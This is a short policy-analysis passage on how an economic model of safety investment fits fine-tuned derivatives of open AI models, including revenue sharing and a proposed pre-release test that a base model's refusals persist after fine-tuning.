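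Several of the model's assumptions fit open derivatives badly. In the model, the adapter can only add safety, but fine-tuning often removes it. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but some people choose a derivative because it refuses less. Most makers of derivatives also share no revenue with the base developer. Without shared revenue, the developer in the model has no reason to invest in safety, with or without a rule for adapters, so the result about weak rules doesn't apply. Real developers invest anyway, perhaps to protect their reputation.

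The warning applies most to commercial derivatives. If the clinic firm paid Larch's developer a share of its sales, and a law required tests only from makers of popular derivatives, the developer might leave more of the safety work to the firm. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by also requiring the developer to show, before release, that Larch's refusals persist after ordinary fine-tuning.
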